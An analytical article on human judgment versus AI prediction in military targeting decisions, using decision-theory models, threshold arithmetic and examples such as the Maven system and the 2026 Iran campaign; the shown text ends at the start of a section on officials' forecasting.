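# Human Judgment and AI Prediction in Military and National-Security Decisions

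## How a prediction becomes a decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone imagery, to combine reports from many sensors into one picture, and to suggest targets and plans. Most of this software consists of decision support systems, which process data and offer assessments or recommendations to a person who decides. Their output is usually an estimate, such as a 95 percent chance that a building houses a missile battery. Even if that figure is sound, the commander still has to decide whether 95 percent is enough to bomb the building. That depends on how much the battery matters and how bad it would be to hit a block of flats instead, neither of which can be determined from the imagery.

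Officers, economists and lawyers disagree about how AI affects the part of the decision left to people. Some expect that part to become more valuable as estimates become easier to produce. Others want machines to take over more of it. Critics of both views suspect that people keep this role in name only, approving what software has in effect chosen. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "judgment" for two different things. The quickest way to see the difference is to break a decision into its parts.

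### Data, prediction, judgment, action

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses a scheme from economics that divides any decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data come from sensors and records, and might include drone video, radar returns, intercepted calls or a ten-year-old database entry for a street address. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information. That information can be about the future, such as where a convoy will be at dawn, or about something already true but unconfirmed, such as what a building is for. Recognising a face or translating a radio message counts as prediction in this sense. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Action carries out the choice, and its effects, such as a crater or an enemy who moves, become new data.

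Officers know a very similar sequence, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd introduced to describe how people make decisions in a contest. Goldfarb and Lindsay match the steps of the two sequences as follows, illustrated here with a suspected missile site.

| Part of a decision | Phase of the loop | At a suspected missile site |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Observe | A drone films a walled compound |
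| Prediction | Orient | Software puts the chance that the compound is military at 95 percent |
| Judgment | Decide | A commander weighs the missiles against the risk of killing civilians |
| Action | Act | Aircraft strike, or the drone keeps watching |

They also use the loop to summarise the history of military automation. In the industrial era, engines and long-range weapons mechanised the "act" phase. Digital sensors and networks then automated much of the "observe" phase. Machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from example data instead of following hand-written rules, has now begun to automate the "orient" phase.

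This division is older than the software. Herbert Simon wrote in 1959 that a real decision involves "some goals or values, some facts about the environment, and some inferences". Goldfarb and Lindsay quote this line in a later article and equate values with judgment, facts with data, and inferences with prediction. The website OODA Loop reprints the line with their interpretation.

Boyd's loop is less tidy than this match suggests, however. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes the sketch Boyd drew in 1995. Orientation sits at its centre, shaped by culture and previous experience, and a path runs from it straight to action, bypassing "decide". An officer's sense of what matters is presumably part of that culture and experience. So the economists added the clear line between working out the facts and weighing their worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that in any real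 organisation the phases run in parallel with complicated feedback, and claim only that the cycle is a useful heuristic. That seems right, since it lets one ask at any step in a targeting process whether somebody is estimating something or valuing something.

### Two meanings of "judgment"

In everyday speech, judgment means weighing evidence to reach a belief. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2014) describes a well-known case. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in April 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, whether the plan was feasible. They answered that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success", and senior officials cited the Chiefs' judgment in their debates for weeks afterwards.

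The Chiefs had given a vague estimate of the chance of success, which is a prediction in the scheme above. It did not cover how much the United States would gain from the fall of the Cuban government or lose from a failed landing. Even if every adviser had agreed that the chance was exactly 30 percent, they could still have disagreed about whether to go ahead.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) acknowledge that "judgment" has a broad meaning but use it for one narrow skill, working out payoffs. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A prediction gives the chance that the payment is fraudulent. If the bank were certain either way, it would know what to do. When it is unsure, it also needs judgment to work out how much it would lose by approving a fraudulent payment and how much by turning away an honest customer.

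In symbols, their decision-maker picks the action x that gives the largest value of

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s).

Here θ is the true state of the world, which nobody knows for certain, and s is the signal that a prediction supplies. F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over possible states given that signal. The payoff from taking action x when the state is θ is u(x, θ), and the integral averages that payoff over all the states, weighted by their probability. A better prediction narrows F but doesn't change u. Textbook decision theory usually takes u as known, whereas Agrawal and colleagues assume that discovering it takes a person time and effort. The economic case for human judgment rests on that assumption.

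The function u is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is so that a person can compare choices. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021), by three US Air Force officers, gives an example in which a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier with no losses scores 1,000. Sinking two carriers and losing two jets also scores 1,000 (2,000 less 1,000), so a commander whose values match these numbers should be indifferent between the two results. If she strongly prefers one, the numbers misstate her values, and she has to change them or software that uses them will make choices she would not.

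The same article describes a fighter pilot hunting a missile battery, who can attack from long range or from close in. With either approach, the pilot and the battery may each survive or be lost, so there are four possible outcomes. The choice therefore depends on eight probabilities, four for each approach, and on four values, one for each outcome. Data from sensors, test ranges and past engagements can help estimate the probabilities, but not how to weigh the pilot's life, the lives of bystanders and the destruction of the battery on one scale. For a whole force, Goldfarb and Lindsay say, the utility function combines the mission's positive objectives with its negative constraints, or rules of engagement, which are orders specifying when, against whom and within what limits troops may use force. CNAS (2017), a report from a Washington think tank, similarly says that foreign-policy forecasts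 help officials only if someone also develops ways of "mapping outcomes to measures of utility".

Arguments about military AI go wrong when they confuse judgment as weighing evidence with judgment as applying values. Suppose an advocate shows that software estimates the position of enemy launchers better than experienced analysts do. That result is about weighing evidence, and it doesn't settle how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would be worth. Similarly, a general who insists that war will always need human judgment, but means an experienced officer's sense of what the enemy is up to, is defending a kind of prediction. Whether people or machines predict better is an empirical question, and the answer may be machines. DeWees and colleagues would leave probabilities almost entirely to machines and keep the values for people. It helps to reserve "judgment" for the values and to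 call the weighing of evidence an estimate.

### What the software produces

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems called military AI. Vision models find weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. Other models sift radar, thermal and seismic signals, or phone calls and social-media posts, and platforms combine the results into a single operational picture. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft briefings and reports. Cruder decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when engineers built them by hand from decision trees. Machine learning has changed how engineers build these systems more than what the systems are for.

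The best-known example in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting and intelligence platform, built by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone footage. Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), the platform now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool proposes which aircraft or battery should attack each target and with which munition.

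Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven also generated whole strike packages and relied on Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax.

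Use of Maven has grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began between those dates, on 28 February. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the same conference as Mazol that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many strikes hit their intended targets or how valuable those hits were. In March, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the military to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding, by the end of September. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski,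 2026) reported a Polish contract on 30 November.

Most of what Maven displays is prediction in the economists' sense. A yellow box, for example, is an estimate that some pixels are a launcher. Ranking targets by strategic importance, however, also requires a scale of importance, and that scale is part of a utility function even if nobody has written it down as one. Wood and colleagues place decision support in three phases of the loop. It helps to observe and orient, then generates and ranks courses of action for the "decide" phase, where Goldfarb and Lindsay locate judgment. A commander who picks from the top of a ranked list is therefore relying partly on somebody else's values.

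### A worked example

The figures that follow are invented to show how values and probabilities combine, but the situation is real. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths.

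Suppose that a commander can strike a site or hold fire. Striking a military site gains B, striking a civilian one costs C, and holding fire scores zero. Let p be the probability that the site is military. A strike then brings B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value, the average result over many such cases, is

pB − (1 − p)C.

Striking is the better choice when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, and so

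p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given what the outcomes are worth. Prediction supplies p and judgment supplies B and C. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a missile battery.

Suppose two commanders look at the same screen and believe the same estimate, p = 0.95. The bolder one thinks that striking a civilian site is nine times as bad as striking a military site is good, so C = 9B and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. This commander strikes, for an expected gain of 0.95B − 0.45B = 0.50B. The more cautious commander sets C at 99B, which raises the threshold to 0.99. A strike would then lose 4B on average, so this commander holds fire. The two agree on the facts, and more imagery would change the cautious commander's decision only if it raised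 p above 0.99.

Doctors use the same arithmetic, and sometimes work backwards from a threshold to how someone weighs the two possible errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a patient who chooses treatment whenever the risk of disease is 5 percent or more considers a missed disease 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. Similarly, an order to strike only at 99 percent certainty implies that a mistaken strike is 99 times as bad as failing to strike a valid target, even if whoever wrote the order never made that comparison.

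A threshold also explains how a leader can be more doubtful than the advisers and still act. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, most published accounts agree that Barack Obama thought it less likely than his advisers did that Osama bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound that US forces raided in 2011. Obama's decision to order the raid was consistent with his doubts if the potential gain was large enough to bring the threshold below even his lower estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the raid's success does not prove the risk was reasonable. DeWees and colleagues similarly point out that good decisions sometimes turn out badly.

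What, then, is a piece of prediction software worth? Suppose that 80 percent of candidate sites are military, and that a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) flags 90 percent of the military sites and 10 percent of the civilian ones. Out of 100 sites:

| | Military | Civilian | Total | Chance that such a site is military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 2 | 74 | 97.3% |
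| Not flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 | 30.8% |
| All candidates | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

Without the classifier, every site has an 80 percent chance of being military. That is below both commanders' thresholds, so both hold fire everywhere and score zero. With the classifier, the bolder commander strikes the 74 flagged sites, gaining 72B and losing 2 × 9B = 18B. The net gain is 54B over 100 sites, so the classifier is worth 0.54B per site to this commander. For the more cautious commander, the same strikes would gain 72B and lose 198B. A flagged site is 97.3 percent likely to be military, which is below this commander's 99 percent threshold, so the cautious commander still holds fire everywhere and gains nothing from the classifier.

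If the hit rate stays at 90 percent, the more cautious commander starts to benefit once the program wrongly flags fewer than about 3.6 percent of civilian sites. At 1 percent, the program is worth 0.52B per site to that commander, almost as much as the cruder version was worth to the bolder one. The bolder commander gains only another 0.16B from the improvement. How valuable better AI would be to an army therefore depends on what the army values.

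The software is equally useless at the other extreme. A commander who set C at a quarter of B would have a threshold of 20 percent and would strike even the unflagged sites, which are 30.8 percent likely to be military, so the classifier could not change the decision. A prediction is useful only when it can change the action, which this classifier can do only for thresholds between 30.8 and 97.3 percent. Medical researchers apply the same test. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer that returns after a transplant, counts a model as useful only at thresholds where it beats both treating everyone and treating no one.

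### What the sum leaves out

The calculation above scored holding fire at zero, which favors caution because a battery left intact may later shoot down an aircraft. If M is the harm from sparing a real target, the threshold for firing falls to C / (B + M + C). With M = 5B, the more cautious commander's threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.943, so that commander would now fire on a site with a 0.95 probability of being a real target.

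The change can also reverse the classifier's effect. If the bolder commander assigns a loss of M = 3B to each missed target, the threshold falls to 0.69. That is below 80 percent, so without software this commander would strike all 100 candidates, 20 of them civilian. With the classifier, the commander would strike 74, 2 of them civilian. In the original calculation, the classifier had the same error rates but raised this commander's strikes from 0 to 74. Whether accurate software leads to more or fewer strikes and civilian deaths therefore depends on the values of the people who use it. Anyone who claims that targeting AI is humane or inhumane in itself leaves out those values.

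B also depends on predictions. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), the law professor Michael Schmitt says that an attacker should discount a target's value by the chance that the weapon fails to destroy it and the chance that destroying it fails to bring the hoped-for effect. If destroying such sites brings that effect only four times in ten, the gain shrinks to 0.4B. With C still at 9B, the threshold rises to 0.957, so the bolder commander should also leave the 95 percent site alone.

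The probability p is itself uncertain. For a single choice, a commander who knows only that p lies somewhere between 0.90 and 1.00 can use the average, but that average may be wrong. Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* observes that the first layer of uncertainty with autonomous weapons is whether the system reliably identifies the intended target. The same concern applies to a classifier that only advises. The 97.3 percent above depends on error rates measured in some particular setting and on a guess about how many candidate sites are military. If the true share of military sites is 50 percent instead of 80, a flagged site is only 90 percent likely to be military, and the bolder commander gains nothing from the flag. A false-alarm rate of 40 percent instead of 10 has the same effect. If the share is any lower or the false-alarm rate any higher,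 the commander loses on average by acting on a flag, and the yellow boxes on the display do not show that anything has changed.

The most important factor that the rule p > C/(B + C) omits is the law. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) lists three points at which international humanitarian law applies to a strike: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and whether the attacker takes effective precautions. All three depend on estimates, but none can be reduced to that rule.

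Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with 174 member states, requires attackers who are in doubt about a target's status to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not serving the enemy. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's law of war manual adopted a similar presumption in 2023. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, found from the drafting records that the delegates never settled how much doubt is too much. Military manuals and orders use phrases such as "reasonable certainty", "substantial doubt" and "near certainty" without giving a figure. Schmitt and Schauss think a fixed figure would be a mistake, because the tolerable doubt varies with the circumstances. As Schmitt puts it, "the greater the value of a target, the more uncertainty may be countenanced". This is very nearly the threshold formula in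 words, since raising B lowers the required p. Schmitt and Schauss also write out their own formulae, though they warn against reading them as "mechanical deterministic calculations".

Schmitt and Schauss find general agreement that nobody may attack on speculation, however valuable the target would be. They describe a stricter minimum proposed by the legal scholar Adil Haque, who would require a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. The evidence must clearly favour that conclusion and be solid enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, Haque lets the required certainty vary. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader whom the attacker cannot wait to identify better, while attacking a member of the group who does minor paperwork might require near-certainty.

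The other two duties change the calculation in different ways. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The illustration leaves out this harm. Precaution requires an attacker to check again when feasible, which adds a third option to striking and holding fire. If C/(B + C) were 0.20, the calculation could favor bombing a building that was probably someone's home, but a commander who did so would be breaking the law.

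## The view that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable

Software has made it easier to estimate the probability in a strike decision, but somebody still has to supply the values. Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, conclude from this that AI will make people more important in war. Their argument relies on the economic distinction between complements and substitutes. When bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter to go with it, so butter is a complement of bread. Rice is a substitute for bread, so demand for it falls. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment is a complement of prediction, so demand for it rises as prediction gets easier. Lindsay repeated the claim early in the Iran war in an article for The Conversation, which his university, Georgia Tech, republished as *US Military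 Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*.

The claim holds only under certain conditions, and the model behind it shows what they are.

### When prediction and judgment help each other

In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, a person chooses between two actions. The safe action always yields S. The risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The world is in one of two states. At the start, the person doesn't know which one, or whether the risky action would yield R or r in either state. The person uses prediction to identify the state and judgment to work out the risky action's payoff in a given state. Judgment takes time, and delay leaves the person worse off.

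Suppose a convoy is crossing a bridge. It is equally likely to belong to the enemy's army or to a militia that might one day change sides. Letting it pass is the safe action. Bombing it is risky because the commander hasn't yet decided whether hurting the army is worth endangering a truce, or whether hurting the militia is worth losing a possible ally. As invented numbers, let the safe action be worth 10 points and bombing be worth either 16 or 0 in each case. Until she has thought a case through, its two values are equally likely.

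A prediction alone doesn't help her. If she learns from software that the convoy is the militia's, but hasn't worked out what hitting the militia is worth, bombing still averages 8 points, so she lets the convoy pass.

Judgment alone may gain her nothing either. Suppose that each hour of thought gives her a 50 percent chance of settling one of the two cases, and that every hour after the first shrinks the payoff by a fifth. On average she keeps about 83 percent of the payoff. Without a prediction, she might start by considering whether to bomb the convoy if it is the army's. If she decides that bombing the army is worthwhile, she still doesn't know whose convoy it is, so bombing averages 12 points (16 if it is the army's, 8 if it is the militia's). If she decides the opposite, she lets the convoy pass for 10 points. The average of the two is 11, which the delay cuts to 9.2, less than the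 10 points she would get by letting the convoy pass immediately.

With both prediction and judgment, she does better than 10. The software predicts that the convoy is militia, so she thinks only about that case and not about an army convoy. Half the time she finds that bombing is worth 16, and half the time she settles for 10. The average is 13, or 10.8 after accounting for the delay.

Agrawal and colleagues write the share of the payoff that survives the delay as

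λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ),

where λ is the chance of settling a case in one period and δ is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps after one period's wait. The easier the judgment, the closer λ̂ is to 1. In the convoy example, the value of a perfect prediction changes with λ̂ as follows.

| λ̂ | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
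| 0.70 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 10.00 | 10.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.92 | 10.12 | 11.96 | 1.84 |
| 1.00 | 11.50 | 13.00 | 1.50 |

In the top row, judgment is so slow that she never uses it, and the prediction is worthless. Over the next two rows, easier judgment makes prediction more valuable, so the two are complements. In the last row, judgment takes no time. She would have thought both cases through anyway, so the prediction saves her less and its value drops. Prediction and judgment have become substitutes in the economist's sense, meaning that further improvement in one makes improvement in the other less valuable. The machine hasn't replaced her, since the prediction still adds 1.5 points.

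The top row shows a problem with applying the theory to a fast war. If each hour of delay reduces the value of acting by 40 percent instead of 20, λ̂ falls to 0.71 and the commander no longer deliberates, with or without the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay question the common assumption that AI will speed up combat, and they expect many AI-enabled wars to drag on. If they are wrong, the software that makes the commander's judgment useful could also speed up combat so much that she has no time to use it.

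The effect of better prediction also depends on the kind of judgment. A related model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. Without good predictions, a cautious commander holds fire unless she sees a hidden opportunity, such as a reason to think the target is more valuable than it looks. Once reliable software identifies the target as real, she is inclined to strike unless she sees a hidden cost. Better prediction therefore lowers the value of judgment about opportunities and raises the value of judgment about costs.

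For a person equally good at both, judgment as a whole gains value only if S − r is more than twice R − S. In the earlier strike example, this means a mistaken strike must be more than twice as bad as a correct one is good. Both commanders easily meet this condition, with ratios of 9 and 99. If a force cared much less about its mistakes, better software could make its officers' judgment less valuable on balance.

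### What changes when a machine can act

Because real battles have far more than two possible states, Agrawal and colleagues sort N states into three groups. In the first k, somebody has already worked out the best action and programmed it, so the machine recognises the state and acts. In states k + 1 to m, the machine can recognise the state but nobody has decided in advance what to do, so a person has to judge. In the rest, the machine can't tell the states apart, and thinking them all through would take more effort than it is worth. The best course there is a default rule, which a machine can follow as easily as a person can.

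People judge the middle group, which contains m − k states. Suppose software recognises 40 of 100 kinds of situation, and 25 of those 40 have programmed responses. People then judge the other 15. If better software recognises 60, people judge 35. But if programmers study those decisions and write rules for 25 of the 35, people judge only 10. Agrawal and colleagues describe both effects, but their model doesn't determine which is larger. So "judgment becomes more valuable" doesn't mean that people will make more of the decisions.

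The model also doesn't establish that the judgment has to be human. The authors state in a footnote that they assume only people can exercise it. Their result is about judgment, whether a person or a machine supplies it.

People may also give up decisions that nobody has programmed. In the 2018 model, a person who monitors more kinds of decision judges each of them less well, so she concentrates on the kinds where judgment matters most and lets the machine's prediction settle the others. She keeps formal authority over all of them, but the machine has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority over those she doesn't monitor. She leaves some decisions to the machine even though her attention would have improved them. As situations that call for judgment become more common, she leaves more to it, because she narrows her attention to judge those situations better. An officer who approves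 hundreds of targets a day has an obvious reason to do the same.

### Four kinds of military task

For military tasks, Goldfarb and Lindsay reduce these conditions to how much relevant data there is and whether anyone can define in advance what counts as a good result.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
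| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracy already keeps records of it and sets clear goals for it. In its June 2022 account of the pair's later work, Georgia Tech cites a civilian parallel, the mining company Rio Tinto. Its driverless trucks haul material on well-mapped routes with predictable traffic and need people mainly when something blocks the road.

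Intelligence and planning have plenty of data too, but somebody has to notice when a change of mission makes the data irrelevant. People therefore have to guide and check the software. Strategy and command lack both good data and agreed aims, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to outperform machines there.

Clear orders are dangerous when data is sparse, because the machine pursues a definite goal based on a wrong picture of the situation. Lindsay's article on Iran suggests that an intelligence failure may have caused the Minab strike. If so, the failure fits this pattern, whatever part software played. The value of the naval installation next to the school as a target was easy to judge, so the mistake would have been about what stood at the point of impact.

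Each cell gives only a typical example, and a single task such as targeting can fall into several cells. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces struck about 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base in the first 38 days. Most commanders would place a similar value on destroying an active air-defence radar, because it threatens aircraft. The value of destroying a factory depends on how long the war will last and what the attacker wants Iran to be like afterwards. Software could rank both kinds of target on one list, though the industrial targets require far more judgment.

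*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives data a larger role than the 2020 essay does. The essay argues that AI prediction makes judgment more valuable, and its table sorts tasks by the amount of data available. The 2022 article adds "quality data" as a second complement to prediction, alongside clear judgment. This is an improvement, because an army can have plenty of data and still have the wrong data. Maven's many sources don't help if the entry for a particular building is ten years out of date. Armies therefore need people to collect, clean and check data as well as people to set aims. The article's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), accordingly predicts that armies that adopt AI will become more complex.

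### Generals and corporals

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that the rank at which an army exercises judgment depends on whether anyone can specify that judgment in advance. A commander who can state exactly which action to take under which conditions needs to judge only once, and machines can then apply the answer to thousands of cases, which concentrates decisions at the top. Similarly, when a medical diagnosis leads to one clear treatment, the developer of a diagnostic program can build in the treatment, and the individual doctor has little left to decide.

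The right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so each prediction needs a new judgment from someone who knows the case. In an army, that person is often junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the phrase "the strategic corporal" from the US general Charles Krulak, who argued in 1999 that a small unit's actions could have large political effects in complicated conflicts. AI extends such a unit's reach. Its members have to read the machine's predictions, ask whether the underlying data are reliable, and decide whether acting on the predictions serves the mission. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that the corporal will need to be a talented hacker who can reprogram a system when it meets an unforeseen problem. They warn armies not to underestimate how much this demands of a corporal.

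Both ways of distributing judgment have drawbacks. If a general sets the rule, any mistake in it affects every strike. Similarly, Lindsay thinks lax rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than any excessive trust in Lavender, the Israeli target-selection program that many commentators blamed. If judgment is spread through the ranks, more people can block a decision or bend it to their own unit's interests, and it becomes harder to hold any one of them responsible. Politicians may also start choosing tactical targets, and junior officers may make choices with political consequences.

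Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the spread to be the larger effect overall, because few situations in war are regular enough for rules written in advance. This prediction is less certain than the claim that judgment matters, because a headquarters under time pressure may prefer to apply a crude rule even to irregular cases.

### Data and judgment as targets

An enemy has a reason to attack whatever it knows a force depends on. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that for an army that uses AI, this includes its data and its judgment. Corrupting data is the more familiar tactic and predates machine learning. During the Vietnam War, a US system called Igloo White fed sensor readings into a central computer that directed air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. According to Lindsay, Vietnamese decoys often misled the system.

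Attacks on judgment aim to make the army unsure what it wants. An enemy can place its forces where any strike will be controversial, spread disinformation among the public, or try to split an alliance over what counts as a legitimate target. It can also change its tactics. A system trained to find tanks in open country becomes less useful if the enemy stops using tanks there, and officers who had agreed on the value of a tank as a target must now decide how to value motorcycles in a market. The new tactic affects both data and judgment, because it makes old data less relevant and raises new questions of value.

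Lindsay goes further in a 2023 article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He suggests that an enemy facing robots may avoid them and attack civilians, extend the fighting to regions without robots, or prolong the war. He sees some signs of this in the US drone campaigns, but the argument is otherwise about incentives and lacks direct evidence. An enemy with a reason to attack an army's judgment may also fail, since outside threats sometimes unite an alliance.

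### What business has that war lacks

The same article attributes AI's success in commerce to the institutions within which companies operate. Companies share technical standards, keep compatible records and can sue a partner who breaks a contract. These arrangements produce reliable data and fairly stable agreement about what people want. War tends to break out where such arrangements are weak, so Lindsay thinks AI's commercial success is a poor guide to its military success.

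He tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. War meets few of them, and three of his comparisons are particularly telling:

- **Clear feedback on clearly defined goals.** War aims are vague and disputed, and they change, so armies fall back on measuring their own activity. The Pentagon's count of targets struck in Iran is a measure of this kind.
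- **A relationship that doesn't change quickly.** Each side in a war tries to make the other's experience out of date. If AI makes war faster, as many people expect, it will also shorten the useful life of the data that AI learns from.
- **Tolerance for error.** This one looks easier to meet, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss. But they accept far less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation, and deciding how much to accept is itself a matter of judgment.

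Training exercises can supply examples for some tactical situations, though Lindsay expects real combat to bring surprises that no exercise included. The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar objection to missile-defence software in the 1980s.

Lindsay also treats the outbreak of war as evidence of unpredictability. He argues that if both sides had known who would win, they could have struck a deal instead of fighting. This argument is too strong. As he says himself, states may also fight because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, and that can happen even if both predicted the outcome correctly.

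He still expects military AI to work where tasks are structured. War is never completely without rules, and armies are institutions whose doctrine and standard procedures break complicated operations into repeatable steps. Automation should therefore work better in supply, personnel and medicine than in combat. It should also suit secret policing, since an authoritarian government with extensive surveillance records and a firm idea of whom it fears has both complements to prediction.

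The Iran war is a hard case for this argument because the United States used AI at great scale in combat. Lindsay's article on the war classes both Maven and Claude as decision support. It credits the results to decades of practice in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and assessing damage, and to the many people who keep the systems running. This explanation is plausible, but the argument can't be tested if it attributes every success to good institutions and every failure to weak ones. Testing it requires some way to measure an army's institutions before the fighting starts. Poland has now bought Maven and could eventually provide a comparison. If Lindsay is right, an army with the same software but less experience of this kind of targeting should get less out of it.

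### What survives language-model agents

Goldfarb and Lindsay built their theory around programs that classify images, translate text or forecast quantities. In 2023 Lindsay described general AI as "still just science fiction" and said that all the AI then attracting attention, including chatbots, was automated prediction. By 2026, software agents based on language models could plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The objection is that language models now do some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserved for people, as Claude did when it helped rank targets in Iran.

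A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, and one thing it can predict is what a commander would say a target is worth. Saying that the model only predicts is therefore the weakest reply. Agrawal and colleagues anticipated something like this in 2018. They wrote that when a person overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the decision becomes data, and with enough examples the machine can learn when to expect such drawbacks. Prediction then replaces judgment at the margin. They had defined judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe, because a describable one could become part of the prediction. On that definition, human judgment covers only what machines haven't yet learned, so its scope can shrink as they learn more.

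Some of the work classed as judgment in these models could also have been automated from the start. A hidden drawback of a strike may be a fact the commander has overlooked, such as a clinic in the target's basement, and an agent that searches old reports might find the clinic before she does. Finding it doesn't settle how many patients' lives the target is worth, which is a different kind of problem.

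Agrawal and colleagues named limits on how far machines could learn judgment. The one that matters most in war is that rare events give a machine few examples to learn from. A targeting staff may make thousands of similar decisions about launchers, enough for a machine to learn to imitate them, but its government may decide only once in a generation whether to risk a wider war. A language model can draw on what people have written about earlier crises, which weakens this limit, but there are still few cases in which anyone knows how a different choice would have turned out.

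Two of the eight conditions reflect weaknesses of earlier machine learning that language models have reduced. One rules out tasks that need long chains of reasoning or common sense, and the other rules out tasks that require an explanation of the decision. A language model can reason at length and draft a legal justification for a strike, though even a fluent justification may not give the real reason for the recommendation. The conditions about clear feedback and stable relationships remain more relevant because war by its nature violates them. More capable software doesn't settle what a war is for or stop an enemy from adapting.

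The prediction about junior ranks looks the most open to doubt. Commanders who wanted to fix their judgment in advance used to have to write exact rules, so irregular cases went to the corporal. A general can now describe her priorities in ordinary language and have an AI agent apply them to cases she never imagined. That could concentrate command even in irregular situations, because the software would interpret her wishes in place of the corporal. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a shift in this direction, in which military AI pushes "elements of judgment deeper into the system" while people, ideally, spend more time on strategic choices.

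In terms of the three groups of states, agents raise m by recognising more situations, and they raise k by acting in more of them without asking a human. The theory was well supported while m grew faster than k. Lindsay himself asked in 2022 when judgment would be automated, and whether some parts of it never could be. If k catches up, cheaper prediction will no longer make human judgment more valuable in the economists' sense, even if judgment matters as much as ever.

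The claims about enemies and organisations still hold because they don't depend on how the software works. An agent that reads messages and documents gives an enemy more places to plant false ones, and somebody has to check what it has read. Lindsay also argues that people have preferences and values while AI systems "intrinsically do not". Even if he is wrong, an army still has to decide whose values an agent should apply when it ranks targets, and who will answer for the strikes that follow. These questions of authority are a reason to keep people in charge, even if a machine could copy a commander's judgment perfectly at no cost.

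## The view that machines should take over more of the decision

Keeping people in charge does harm if they estimate badly or decide too late. Some officers and analysts therefore want software to draft plans, compare them and sometimes act on its own, rather than only give estimates to a commander. They have good evidence that people are poor forecasters and that AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best of them. Their evidence about speed is weaker, and their evidence that AI plans well in war is the weakest.

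### How badly officials predict

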